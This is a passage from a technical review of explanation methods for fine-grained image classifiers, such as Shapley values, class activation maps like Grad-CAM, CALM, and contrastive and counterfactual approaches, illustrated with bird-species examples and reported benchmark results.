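where d is the number of regions, |S| is the size of S and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Equivalently, one can uncover the regions one by one, credit each with the rise it causes, and average over all orders. If the head comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and the wing adds nothing. If the wing comes first, it gets the full 1. Each part comes first in half the orders, so each gets ½.

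The Shapley values add up to u(D) minus the output with everything hidden, so they satisfy the completeness axiom. Regions that always contribute equally get equal scores, and a region that never contributes gets 0. Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of the summaries for these reasons.

Which answer is right depends on what someone wants to know. If a branch may hide the wing in tomorrow's photographs, occlusion's 0 correctly predicts that the classifier will cope. If the question is whether the classifier has learned to use wings at all, 0 is misleading and ½ is the better answer. But ½ alone doesn't reveal that the wing is a spare, as a comparison with two other simple classifiers shows:

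| The score is 1 if | Occlusion: head, wing | Shapley: head, wing |
|---|---|---|
| the head or the wing is visible | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| the head and the wing are both visible | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| the head is visible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The Shapley value can't distinguish the first two classifiers, and occlusion can't distinguish the first from one that ignores the bird, so it is better to compute both when resources allow. Redundant evidence is likely to be common in bird pictures, since a bird's head and wing often indicate the same species.

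The mask searches have a similar problem. In the first row, the smallest sufficient region is either the head or the wing, and which one the search finds is arbitrary. Covert and colleagues warn that a map of this kind may show only one of a group of correlated features. The smallest destroying region would contain both parts, so running the two searches together, as Korsch and colleagues do, can reveal the part missing from the sufficient region.

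Exact Shapley values are rarely practical to compute because the number of sets doubles with each added region, reaching about 34 million for 25 regions and about 560 trillion for 49. Programs therefore sample some of the sets or orders. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, fits a linear formula as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that a fit to all the sets would give the exact Shapley values.

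Some approximations of the Shapley value lose the property that made it attractive. In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues compute what they call an approximate Shapley value for every point of the last feature grid. They suppress the features around one point, run the rest of the network, and subtract the result from the original prediction. This is occlusion applied to features, so it would again give 0 to both the head and the wing.

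### Adding one region at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, treat attribution as the choice of a small subset of regions, and they tested the idea on CUB. Their method starts from a map made by some other method. It cuts the photograph into a grid of patches, ranks the patches by that map, and groups patches of similar rank into sub-regions, 25 of them in the CUB experiments that began with a map. A greedy search then adds whichever sub-region most increases the sum of four scores:

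- **Confidence:** how certain a specially trained network is about the visible part.
- **Effectiveness:** how much the chosen sub-regions differ from one another in their features.
- **Consistency:** how closely the features of the visible part match a target, such as the features of the whole photograph.
- **Collaboration:** how far the features of the remaining part are from that target.

The method ranks the sub-regions in the order it adds them. Ranking all 25 requires testing 25 + 24 + … + 1 = 325 sets, with separate runs for the visible part and the remainder, in addition to computing the starting map.

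"Submodular" in the paper's subtitle means that the objective has diminishing returns, so a region never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. If such an objective also never falls as regions are added, a classic theorem guarantees that the greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Chen and colleagues prove that their objective meets both conditions, but only by assuming that each added region contributes to the interpretation. Returns don't diminish when parts work only in combination. If the classifier needs both head and wing, the wing adds nothing on its own but raises the score once the head is visible.

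Chen and colleagues judged the maps by two scores that Petsiuk and colleagues had introduced. The deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability as pixels are removed, highest-ranked first, so lower is better. The insertion score is the corresponding area as pixels are restored, so higher is better. On 600 correctly classified CUB photographs, the search improved every map it started from. The best results came from starting with HSIC-Attribution, a relative of RISE that measures the statistical dependence between masks and output. The search lowered its deletion score from 0.0647 to 0.0613 and raised its insertion score from 0.6843 to 0.7262. The starting map matters a great deal. With 100 separate patches and no starting map, the search had a deletion score of 0.1024 and an insertion score of 0.6159, both worse than HSIC-Attribution alone.

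These gains are less impressive than they look, because the objective includes terms similar to the two tests. The consistency term rewards a visible part that resembles the whole, much as insertion does, and the collaboration term rewards damage to the remainder, much as deletion does. With only those two terms, the search already reached 0.0641 and 0.7181.

A second experiment used 400 misclassified bird images. Chen and colleagues searched each image for regions that raised the probability of the correct species. The highest probability reached during the search averaged 0.45, compared with 0.25 when they followed HSIC-Attribution's ranking. They interpret the regions left dark as the cause of the error. This is a useful lead, but testing hundreds of partly blackened images may also turn up one that the network classifies correctly for unrelated reasons.

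### Training a network to rank the pixels

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, optimise the deletion and insertion scores directly. They train a second network, the explainer, to turn a photograph and a class into a map, with the loss

L = deletion score − insertion score.

Sorting pixels doesn't provide useful gradients for training, since a tiny change in a score either leaves the order unchanged or changes it abruptly. The team therefore uses soft sorting, in which a region can be, for example, 70% in first place and 30% in second. The corresponding masks are partly transparent, and gradients can flow from the classifier's output back through them to the explainer. To save computation during training, the team ranks grid cells instead of single pixels and checks 16 points along each curve. The grid's size and position vary at random so that the explainer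 doesn't adapt to one layout.

Once trained, the explainer produces a map in 0.016 seconds, while a rival method that optimises the scores separately for each picture takes 13.6 seconds. On ImageNet, with the vision transformer ViT-B/16, it reached a deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611. Three extra training steps on each picture improved these to 0.122 and 0.649, the best in the comparison. As with subset selection, good results on these scores show mainly that the optimisation worked. Whether the scores measure what a model uses is a separate dispute. The comparison also measured how far the model's score falls when the map dims the picture, which was not part of the loss. On this measure, a method called TIS beat even the refined maps for ViT-B/16. For a second transformer, ViT-B/32, the refined maps won on this measure too.

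Without the extra steps, the explainer is fast because it never runs the classifier on the photograph it is explaining. This matters for faithfulness, since the map is only a prediction of how the classifier would respond, learned from other pictures. If someone scrambled the classifier's weights, the map for a given photograph and class would stay the same until the explainer was retrained. Every new classifier also needs its own explainer. Schinagl and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, not on a fine-grained collection such as CUB, which has about 30 training photographs per species. That may be too few for the explainer to learn which small mark separates two sparrow species.

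### What fills the gap

An image classifier requires a value at every pixel, so each method has to replace the region it hides with something, and the map shows importance relative to that replacement. Zeiler and Fergus use grey, as does LIME. RISE and the subset search use black, while Fong et al. and Korsch et al. use blur.

The red-winged blackbird is black with a red patch on its shoulder. Covering the patch with a black square leaves nearly a plain black wing, which is evidence for other species. The same square changes almost nothing on the bird's black back, so the back scores close to zero, as black plumage does in integrated gradients with a black baseline. Blurring the patch leaves a red smudge, so the score may barely change if the classifier relies on the patch's colour.

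The pixels that replace a hidden region can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. Blur avoids such hard edges, but they found that classifiers compensate well for small blurred regions by using the surroundings and the coarse information that remains. For this reason, Covert and colleagues don't count blur as full removal. Korsch and colleagues still chose it for their bird images because it erases fine markings while keeping the picture close to the images the network was trained on.

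Covert and colleagues argue that the only replacement consistent with both the model and the data is an average over everything that could plausibly fill the hidden region, given what is still visible. A generative model can approximate this average, though Korsch and colleagues rejected that option because it is slow and needs its own training on related images. It would also make redundant evidence harder to detect. If the blackbird's shoulder is hidden but the rest of the bird identifies the species, a good generative model will restore the red patch. The score will hardly change, and the map will give the patch almost no importance, even if the classifier relies on it.

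## Activation methods: reading the last feature maps

Activation methods use the last feature maps of a convolutional network, where the values are still arranged as a grid over the image. Because these values come from inside the network, most activation methods don't need replacement content. *Grad-CAM* explains that deep layers are chosen because they respond to meaningful patterns such as parts of objects, while the fully connected layers that follow them in many networks lose the positions. Activation methods therefore treat a region as important if the last feature maps have high values there and those values raise the class score.

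Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the simplest method, class activation mapping or CAM. It applies to networks that average each of the last feature maps and then compute a weighted sum. Let Aₖ(i) be the value of feature map k in grid cell i, N the number of cells, and wₖ the weight of feature map k for the class. The logit is

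S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σᵢ Aₖ(i).

The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so the same logit is also

S = (1/N) Σᵢ M(i), with M(i) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i).

The grid M is the class activation map. If a cell has the value 4 in a feature map for crown stripes, with weight 0.5, and the value 1 in a feature map for red patches, with weight −1, its score is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. A program enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, blending smoothly between cells. Zhou and colleagues set the constant term of the sum to zero, so the cell scores account for the whole logit. In the four-region toy classifier, if each region is one cell and the cells are summed rather than averaged, the map for species A is 3, 2, 1, 0.

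Zhou and colleagues also tried CAM on CUB, with a linear classifier that classified 63.0% of the birds correctly. They drew a box around the bright area of each map and counted it as a success if its overlap with the annotated box was at least half of the two boxes' combined area. The success rate was 41.0%, against 5.5% by chance. Retraining on the cropped birds raised the classification accuracy to 67.8%. The success rate is a poor measure of faithfulness, since a classifier that relies on the head should produce a box around the head rather than the whole bird.

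### Weights for other networks

VGG-16 has several fully connected layers after its feature maps, so it has no single weight per feature map and class. To use CAM, Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers and retrain, which raised the network's ImageNet error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM leaves the network alone and uses the average gradient as the weight:

αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i), map(i) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i)).

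If the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the slope is wₖ/N in every cell, and Grad-CAM equals the positive part of CAM up to a constant factor. The ReLU removes cells that lower the score, on the assumption that they probably belong to other objects. But in a photograph of a single bird, those cells may show parts of the bird that don't match the species being scored.

Averaging the slopes can also lose evidence. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that averaging treats each feature map as equally relevant everywhere. Suppose a feature map for red has the value 2 on a blackbird's shoulder and 2 on some berries, with a slope of +1 at the shoulder, −1 at the berries and 0 elsewhere. The average slope is 0, so Grad-CAM ignores this feature map and gives the shoulder no credit for its colour. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies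 each value by its own slope, which gives 2 at the shoulder and −2 at the berries.

Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, object that averaging favours feature maps that respond over a large area. In their example, the grid has 80 cells, and three feature maps respond in 15, 4 and 2 of them, with a slope of 1 wherever they respond. Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest pattern nearly vanishes. On a bird, the smallest might be the eye-ring and the largest the belly. Grad-CAM++ discards negative slopes and multiplies each remaining slope g by a factor before adding them up:

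a = g² / (2g² + g³ Σⱼ Aₖ(j)).

In practice, the factor does very little to even out the weights, as it is meant to do. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, divide its numerator and denominator by g² to get 1 / (2 + g Σⱼ Aₖ(j)), where the second term in the denominator is usually small compared with 2. For a sample photograph in VGG-16, most factors were between 0.48 and 0.53, and 10,000 other photographs gave similar results. If every factor were ½, the three weights in the example would be 7.5, 2 and 1, the same proportions as before. Grad-CAM++ is therefore practically Grad-CAM without the negative slopes. Lerma and Lucas also found mistakes in the derivation of Grad-CAM++, and occasional factors above half a million where the denominator was close to zero.

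Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients, which seems to weaken the link between the map and the class, as it does in guided backpropagation. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised only the final classifying layer of a network for brain scans, the Grad-CAM++ maps had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the originals, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM.

Score-CAM weights feature maps by their measured effect on the class score instead of by gradients. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph in which the feature map with the highest Grad-CAM weight covers the animal's head. Keeping only that area raised the class score less than keeping the areas marked by two feature maps with lower weights. Score-CAM therefore enlarges each feature map, scales its values to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the photograph by it and runs the network on the result. The rise in the class score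 over that of a baseline image determines the feature map's weight.

Score-CAM is essentially RISE with masks taken from the network instead of random ones, so the darkened surroundings can affect the score here too. It needs one run per feature map, or 512 for VGG-16, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that it took about eight times as much computation as Grad-CAM. Wang and colleagues judged the maps by average drop, the percentage by which the class probability falls when only the top-ranked half of the pixels remains (rises count as zero). Score-CAM averaged 31.5% and Grad-CAM 47.8%. This test favours Score-CAM because Score-CAM chooses its weights in a similar way, by running the network on masked photographs.

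For many bird classifiers, the choice between gradient-based weights matters less than these disputes suggest. In a ResNet, the last feature maps feed directly into average pooling, so the gradient of the class score is the same in every cell of a given feature map. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give identical maps at that layer, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note. Grad-CAM++ differs mainly by dropping the feature maps that count against the class.

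### A bird's eye on a coarse grid

The last feature maps of a ResNet-50 have 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide. *Grad-CAM* uses a 14 by 14 grid in VGG-16, with cells 16 pixels wide. An eye 8 pixels across fills one sixteenth of a cell in the ResNet-50 grid and a quarter of one in the VGG-16 grid. The enlarged map looks smooth, but it has only 49 or 196 independent values. If the eye shares a cell with the base of the bill, no choice of weights can separate them. The cell's value may also depend on pixels far outside the cell, and a finer grid would not fix that.

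Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues consider a grid too coarse if the target spans fewer than about two cells in each direction, or four in all. The brightest point of an enlarged map lies at the centre of a cell, and a smaller target might not contain a centre. On the 7 by 7 grid, the target must span about 64 by 64 pixels, roughly the size of a whole head in a close portrait. The 8-pixel eye would need a 56 by 56 grid, which exists only in the early layers of these networks.

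Applying Grad-CAM to an early layer doesn't work well, because early feature maps respond to edges and colours on the bird and in the reeds behind it, and one weight per feature map can't separate them. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, measured the damage on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, blurring the lower-ranked half of the pixels:

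| Method | Average drop, 14 by 14 grid | Average drop, 56 by 56 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5% | 83.8% |
| LayerCAM | 24.3% | 30.8% |
| FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights | 18.7% | 19.7% |

LayerCAM weights each cell of a feature map by that cell's own positive gradient. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, counts it among the most influential high-resolution variants. However, its maps may depend little on the classifier. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised the final classification layer, LayerCAM maps computed at the last convolutional layer had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals.

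FG-CAM is the method that Qiu and colleagues propose. It starts at the last layer, where the class evidence is clearest, and carries the map down to finer layers in three steps:

1. Multiply each of the last feature maps by its Grad-CAM or Score-CAM weight, but don't add the results together yet.
2. Pass every value down through the layers with the z⁺ rule from layer-wise relevance propagation.
3. At the chosen layer, add up the values across the feature maps and remove negative totals.

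The process can continue down to single pixels, where the average drop was 16.8%, compared with 25.5% for ordinary LRP. A variant removes noise between the first two steps by keeping only the strongest patterns in the weighted feature maps.

These results make FG-CAM the better way to sharpen a map of an object, but they don't show that the added detail is specific to a species. The class enters the calculation only at the start, and the z⁺ rule tends to erase differences between classes, as in the cat and spaniel maps of Sixt and colleagues. The coarse maps already separate two animals that are side by side in a photograph, but those for two candidate species of a single bird may overlap. The rule could then highlight much the same feathers for both species. Qiu and colleagues did not test this case.

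Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' SVD-Fusion CAM combines a middle layer with the last one. For each layer, it arranges the slopes in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest patterns in the table, which give every cell of every feature map its own weight. On 859 brain scans, its map's brightest point fell inside the annotated tumour in 43.3% of cases, compared with 25.4% for HiResCAM and 19.9% for Grad-CAM.

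On everyday photographs, adding the middle layer raised this hit rate by 21.4 percentage points for objects covering less than 5% of the image, but by only 1 point for those covering more than 35%. On two other measures of how well the map fits the object, the benefit became a loss at between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, close to the predicted four. These results are good evidence for the rule about grid size but weaker evidence that the maps are faithful, because a tumour outline, like a beak keypoint, doesn't show what the network used. None of the experiments included a fine-grained dataset.

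### What the brightness stands for

To display a class activation map, programs usually set negative cells to 0 and divide by the largest value. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, object that the network doesn't compute with the resulting numbers and that they have no clear meaning. Their main argument uses the fact that softmax depends only on differences between logits. In the toy classifier, adding 3 to every cell for both species raises the logits from 6 and 4 to 18 and 16. The probabilities stay the same, but the displayed map for A changes:

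| Region | Original cell value | Brightness | Value after adding 3 | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Breast | 2 | 0.67 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Wing | 1 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |

The background is now half as bright as the head, although both versions classify every photograph identically. Subtracting the smallest value before dividing fixes this example, since both versions then give 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, but it doesn't fix the underlying problem. If we instead add 4 to the background cell alone, again for both species, the probabilities still don't change, but A's cell values become 3, 2, 1 and 4, so the background is the brightest region under either rescaling.

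The displayed map also breaks two of the axioms that supporters of integrated gradients rely on. Its values no longer add up to the model's output, and a cell that lowers the score gets the same 0 as a cell with no effect.

Before rescaling, CAM's values are exact parts of the logit, and the logits did change, from 6 to 18 for A. The unrescaled map can therefore be defended as explaining the logit. The objection is stronger when the heat map is read in the usual way, as showing why the network predicted this species.

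### CALM: a model with the map built in

Kim and colleagues respond by changing the classifier. Their model, class activation latent mapping or CALM, treats the location of the decisive evidence as an unknown, z, which can be any cell of the grid. One branch of the network outputs p(z|x), the probability that the evidence in photograph x lies in cell z. Another outputs p(y|x, z), the probability of class y if it does. Their product is the map, and the prediction is its sum over the cells:

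p(y, z|x) = p(y|x, z) × p(z|x), p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y, z|x).

For example, suppose the model assigns location probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 to the head, breast, wing and background cells, and the probability of species A in those cells is 0.95, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying the two gives a map for A of 0.475, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.05, which adds up to a predicted probability of 0.765. Each number in the map is the probability that the evidence was in that cell and the class was A. Adding a constant to all the classes' scores in a cell has no effect, because the softmax now operates within each cell.

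Nobody has labelled z, so Kim and colleagues tried two ways of training without it. The marginal likelihood version minimises −log Σ_z p(y, z|x) for the correct class y, which rewards a high total wherever it comes from. The expectation-maximisation (EM) version first uses the current model to estimate how likely each cell is to hold the evidence, given the correct class. It then holds those estimates fixed and minimises

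−Σ_z p(z|x, y) log p(y, z|x).

| Accuracy | Ordinary classifier | CALM, EM | CALM, marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 70.6% | 71.8% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet | 74.5% | 70.4% | 70.6% |

The loss on ImageNet fits Kim and colleagues' explanation that a simpler last step leaves more for the earlier layers to compute. The 12-point gap between the two versions on CUB is harder to explain. The gradient of the logarithm of a sum is the average of the gradients of the terms' logarithms, weighted by each term's share of the sum. Those shares are the EM estimates, which Kim and colleagues recompute from the current weights at every step. The two formulas therefore have the same gradient, so the gap probably comes from some other detail of the training.

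CALM satisfies completeness, since the map's scores add up to the predicted probability. It also satisfies sensitivity at the level of cells, because a cell has a positive score exactly when it contributes to that sum. Kim and colleagues also claim implementation invariance, but this holds only if the cell-by-cell probabilities count as part of the model's output. A network that stored these probabilities one cell to the left, wrapping round at the edge, would classify every photograph as the original network does but produce a shifted map.

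Kim and colleagues report that the EM version of CALM agrees better with annotated bird parts than CAM does, and that blurring its highest-ranked pixels reduces accuracy on CUB more. However, CALM and CAM explain different networks in the blurring test, so the difference may partly reflect how blur affects each network. CALM also explains a retrained model, not the original one. It can't show why an existing classifier confused two gulls, only how the retrained one tells them apart, and the two may rely on different features even if their accuracy is similar. CALM is therefore an option for people who are still choosing a classifier.

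### Maps that change little between species

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, tested whether maps change when they should. Consistency measures how similar the map stays when an altered photograph, such as a mirrored or brightened one, leaves the prediction unchanged (the program mirrors the map back before comparing). Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the prediction changes, either because of an altered photograph or because the map comes from an earlier stage of training. Both use SSIM, and the COSE score is their harmonic mean:

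COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity).

A method with a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3 would score only 0.45.

Grad-CAM averaged 64.7% across five datasets, the highest of seven methods. On bird species with a ResNet-50, it fell to 44.0%, while integrated gradients reached 60.1%. Daroya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM maps vary too little on fine-grained data, and suggest that the maps' large bright areas hide small differences. Grad-CAM's score depends heavily on the network, though. On the same birds, it scored 60.6% with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, and 64.8% with the transformer ViT-B/16. Integrated gradients' lead on ResNet-50 also calls for some caution, because SSIM inflates the scores of noisy maps, as Binder and colleagues warned.

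A small change between two classes' maps is not always a fault. In the toy classifier, faithful maps of the two species' logits agree in three of the four regions. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* describes the same overlap in real networks, where CAM shows everything that supports a class, including features that similar classes share. Finer-CAM, a recent variant, therefore maps the difference between two class scores.

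## Contrastive and counterfactual methods: why this species and not that one

Contrastive methods such as Finer-CAM compare the predicted class, P, with a rival class, Q, to try to avoid maps that cover the whole bird. Elisha and colleagues call a map pointwise if it explains one class without comparing it with another. In a contrastive map, a region matters only to the extent that it favoured P over Q.

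The idea comes from research on how people explain things to one another. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, notes that people often ask for an explanation because they expected something else to happen. Suppose a program correctly labels a picture as a crow, and someone asks why it isn't a magpie. A helpful answer would mention the white plumage that a magpie has and this bird lacks. Pointing to the beak, wings and feet wouldn't help, because the questioner already knows it is a bird.

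The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a rule called the Difference Condition, which holds that to explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. The philosopher Dennis Temple objected that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", so contrastive questions are nothing special. Lipton replied that answering "why P and not Q?" requires fully explaining both P and not-Q, whereas a contrast can be explained with much less. Miller illustrates this with a program that identifies insects and spiders from features such as legs, eyes and wings. If we know only that the animal has four wings, we can't fully explain why the program's output was "bee", but we can explain why it was "bee" rather than "fly", since flies have two wings.

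In Miller's formal version, the answer pairs the four wings in the picture with the two wings that "fly" would have required. A heat map can mark the four wings, but it can't show the two-winged alternative. Some of the methods below only mark regions of the original photograph. Others supply the second part of the pair with a counterfactual, an altered image or feature grid that the model assigns to Q.

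### Subtracting one logit from another

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, replace the class logit in Grad-CAM with a weighted difference of two logits. The weight of feature map k becomes

αₖ(P, Q) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂(S_P − γS_Q)/∂Aₖ(i) = αₖ(P) − γαₖ(Q),

where S_P and S_Q are the logits and αₖ(P) and αₖ(Q) are the usual Grad-CAM weights for the two classes. The map is again ReLU(Σₖ αₖ(P, Q)Aₖ(i)). The number γ determines how strongly the rival counts, and γ = 0 gives ordinary Grad-CAM. By default, γ is 0.6 and the method averages over the three most similar classes before applying the ReLU.

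Finer-CAM doesn't need a photograph of the competing species, because the classifier's weights contain what it has learned about that species. In one example, Grad-CAM produces nearly the same map of a blue grosbeak for "blue grosbeak" and for "grandala", another blue bird. Finer-CAM gives the blue body a lower score and highlights the wings, where the two species differ.

In the toy classifier with four regions, setting γ = 1 gives scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 for the head, breast, wing and background, so the map highlights only the head. The scores add up to the difference between the logits. Setting γ = 1 also answers the objection that Kim and colleagues raised against CAM, because adding 4 to the background cell for both species cancels out and leaves the map unchanged.

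The default setting loses these advantages. With γ = 0.6, the map is 2.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0, so the breast is a third as bright as the head even though it doesn't help separate the species. Adding 4 to the background for both species would now give the background a score of 1.6, twice that of the breast, without changing any prediction. A γ below 1 keeps more of the bird's outline visible, which may make the map easier to read. The choice of 0.6 is based partly on tests that remove pixels.

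Subtracting Q's Grad-CAM map from P's can lose evidence, because Grad-CAM applies a ReLU to each map before the subtraction. Suppose a cell lowers P's logit by 1 and Q's by 3. It favours P by 2, but both maps show 0 there, and so does their difference. Finer-CAM applies the ReLU after the subtraction, so it removes only cells that favour Q. Those cells can be very informative when the model has made a mistake, and swapping P and Q brings them back.

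An older method reaches almost the same result by way of the loss function used in training. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, pretend that the correct label is Q and compute the cross-entropy loss, J = −log p(Q). The gradient of this loss then takes the place of the logit's gradient in Grad-CAM. Writing out the gradient shows what this contrastive Grad-CAM compares:

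∂J/∂Aₖ(i) = Σ_c p(c) ∂S_c/∂Aₖ(i) − ∂S_Q/∂Aₖ(i).

The first term is the average slope of all the logits, weighted by the classes' probabilities. If the network assigns almost all the probability to P, this average is practically P's slope, and the method matches Finer-CAM with γ = 1. In the toy classifier, the method gives about 1.76, 0, 0, 0, which is the same map multiplied by 0.88. If the network spreads the probability over several species, they all affect the first term, so the map no longer isolates the contrast between P and Q.

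Prabhushankar and colleagues' maps highlight a spoonbill's neck when the contrast class is flamingo, and a convertible's roof when it is coupé. The researchers also contrast the predicted class with itself, which shows what keeps the network from being completely certain. For a picture of a bull mastiff with a cat, the resulting map highlights the cat.

Other attribution methods can be made contrastive in the same way, since they can explain the difference between two logits as well as a single logit. If scores keep their signs, the occlusion score for S_P − S_Q is the score for P minus the score for Q, and the same is true of integrated gradients and Shapley values. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) divides the logit difference among automatically extracted visual concepts instead of regions. It also separates concepts whose effect the two classes share from those that affect only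 one class or contribute directly to the contrast.

A contrastive map still has the weaknesses of the attribution method it is built on. Finer-CAM on a 7 by 7 grid can't separate an eye from the base of the bill. Subtracting two guided backpropagation maps that barely depend on the class would leave little to interpret.

### SCOUT: multiplying three maps

Wang and Vasconcelos multiply maps instead of subtracting them. Their method, SCOUT, looks for regions that count for P, don't count for Q, and are easy for the network to classify:

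D(i) = M_P(i) × (max M_Q − M_Q(i)) × C(i).

The first factor is the map for P, and the second is the complement of the map for Q, so it is highest where Q's map is lowest. The third is a map of the network's confidence. To compute each map, a program multiplies the features in every cell by the corresponding slopes and adds up the results. The confidence map is usually sharper, and Wang and Vasconcelos include it because the maps of two similar birds overlap too much for the first two factors to pick out a small detail.

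If we use the logit maps from the toy classifier and set the confidence to 1 everywhere, we get:

| Region | Map for A | Map for B | Complement of B | Product | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Breast | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction map gives the wing no weight, while the product map gives it some. Removing the wing lowers both logits by 1 and leaves the probability at 0.88, so subtraction better answers "why A rather than B?". The product map includes the wing only because B's map is brighter on the breast.

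This dependence on B's brightest cell can even remove the head from the product. Suppose the breast adds 1 to each logit instead of 2. The logits still differ by 2, and the head still decides the outcome. But B's map is now 1, 1, 1, 0 and its complement is 0, 0, 0, 1, so the product is 0 everywhere.

SCOUT's own formulas use probabilities instead of logits, which avoids the problem when there are only two species. The slope of A's probability then depends only on the difference between the logits, so each map is contrastive and the product marks only the head. With 200 species, the slope of P's probability reflects competition with all the others, weighted by their probabilities, so the map for P isn't a contrast with Q in particular.

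Wang and Vasconcelos tried three measures of confidence. Two use only the classifier's probabilities: the highest probability, and a score that falls as the probabilities become more evenly spread. The third comes from a separate network trained to predict how hard an image is. The third measure did best in their test against annotated bird parts, but a map that includes it partly reflects the separate network, so the other two are safer for understanding the classifier.

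For a full counterfactual explanation, SCOUT makes a second map on a photograph of the rival, with P and Q swapped, and keeps the brightest region of each map. One pair shows the white throat and yellow bill of a Laysan albatross beside the black throat and bill of a sooty albatross. The two regions together supply both halves of Miller's answer, but SCOUT does not test whether swapping them would change the prediction.

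### Swapping regions between two photographs

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, do make the exchange. They start with a photograph I that the network assigns to P and a photograph I′ that it assigns to Q. Their method replaces cells in the last feature grid of I with cells from that of I′:

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ R f(I′).

f(I) is the feature grid, a marks each cell to replace with a 1 and each cell to keep with a 0, and R rearranges the rival's cells so that any of them can go in any position. The method tries to reach a prediction of Q with as few replacements as possible.

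Testing every combination would take too long, so the method proceeds greedily:

1. Try every single swap. With two 7 by 7 grids, there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 of them.
2. Run the rest of the network on each altered grid and keep the swap that gives Q the highest probability.
3. Repeat, leaving out the cells already used, until the network predicts Q.

On CUB, with VGG-16, this took an average of 7.4 swaps for a randomly chosen rival species and 5.3 swaps, or about 11% of the grid, for the species with the most similar attributes. A faster version, which replaces the search in step 2 with gradient-based optimisation, found the same solution about 80% of the time.

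Swapping can reveal that something is missing. In one example, the network mistakes a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird, probably because the red patch on the wing is hard to see. The method copies a red patch from another photograph of the correct species. A map of logit differences could not show this patch because it can only score what is in the original picture.

Some swaps make no anatomical sense, however. In another example, the method replaces a bird's head with the rival's long legs. Such a swap can still shift the logit difference the most. Suppose the wing in the first photograph favours A by 2, the head in the rival photograph favours B by 2, and everything else is neutral. Replacing the wing with the rival's wing shifts the logit difference by 2, while replacing it with the rival's head shifts it by 4. The method therefore chooses the head, which gives the bird two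 heads and one fewer wing. If the network ends in average pooling, which discards positions, there is no penalty for the odd anatomy.

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, discourage such swaps by adding a term for how well the two cells match. For cell i of the original photograph and cell j of the rival, the method maximises

log p(Q | altered grid) + λ log L(i, j), with L(i, j) = exp(uᵢ · u′ⱼ / τ) / Σₘ exp(uᵢ · u′ₘ / τ).

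The vectors u and u′ are features from a second network, trained on images without labels, and L estimates how likely cell j is to show the same part as cell i. The constant λ, set to 0.4, controls the importance of the match, while τ controls how sharply L concentrates on the closest matches. The bird classifier's own features work badly here because it has learned to separate one kind of beak from another. With a single rival photograph, they led to swaps between matching parts only 10.1% of the time, compared with about 22% for the second network's features.

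Vandenhende and colleagues also let the method draw on several photographs of the rival, in case the useful part is hidden in one of them. This raised the time per explanation from about 1 second to nearly 11. Discarding all but the best-matching 10% of pairs before running the classifier brought it back to 1.15 seconds. Their results on CUB with VGG-16 show what each change contributes:

| Method | Swaps between matching parts | Swaps needed |
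|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 8.3% | 5.5 |
| With the matching term | 22.0% | 6.8 |
| With several rival photographs | 13.8% | 3.5 |
| With both, after discarding poor matches | 35.3% | 3.9 |

The matching term makes the swaps easier to understand, but it rules out some of the most effective ones, so more swaps are needed. The explanation is then no longer the smallest change the search can find. Even with the full method, most swaps involve parts that don't match.

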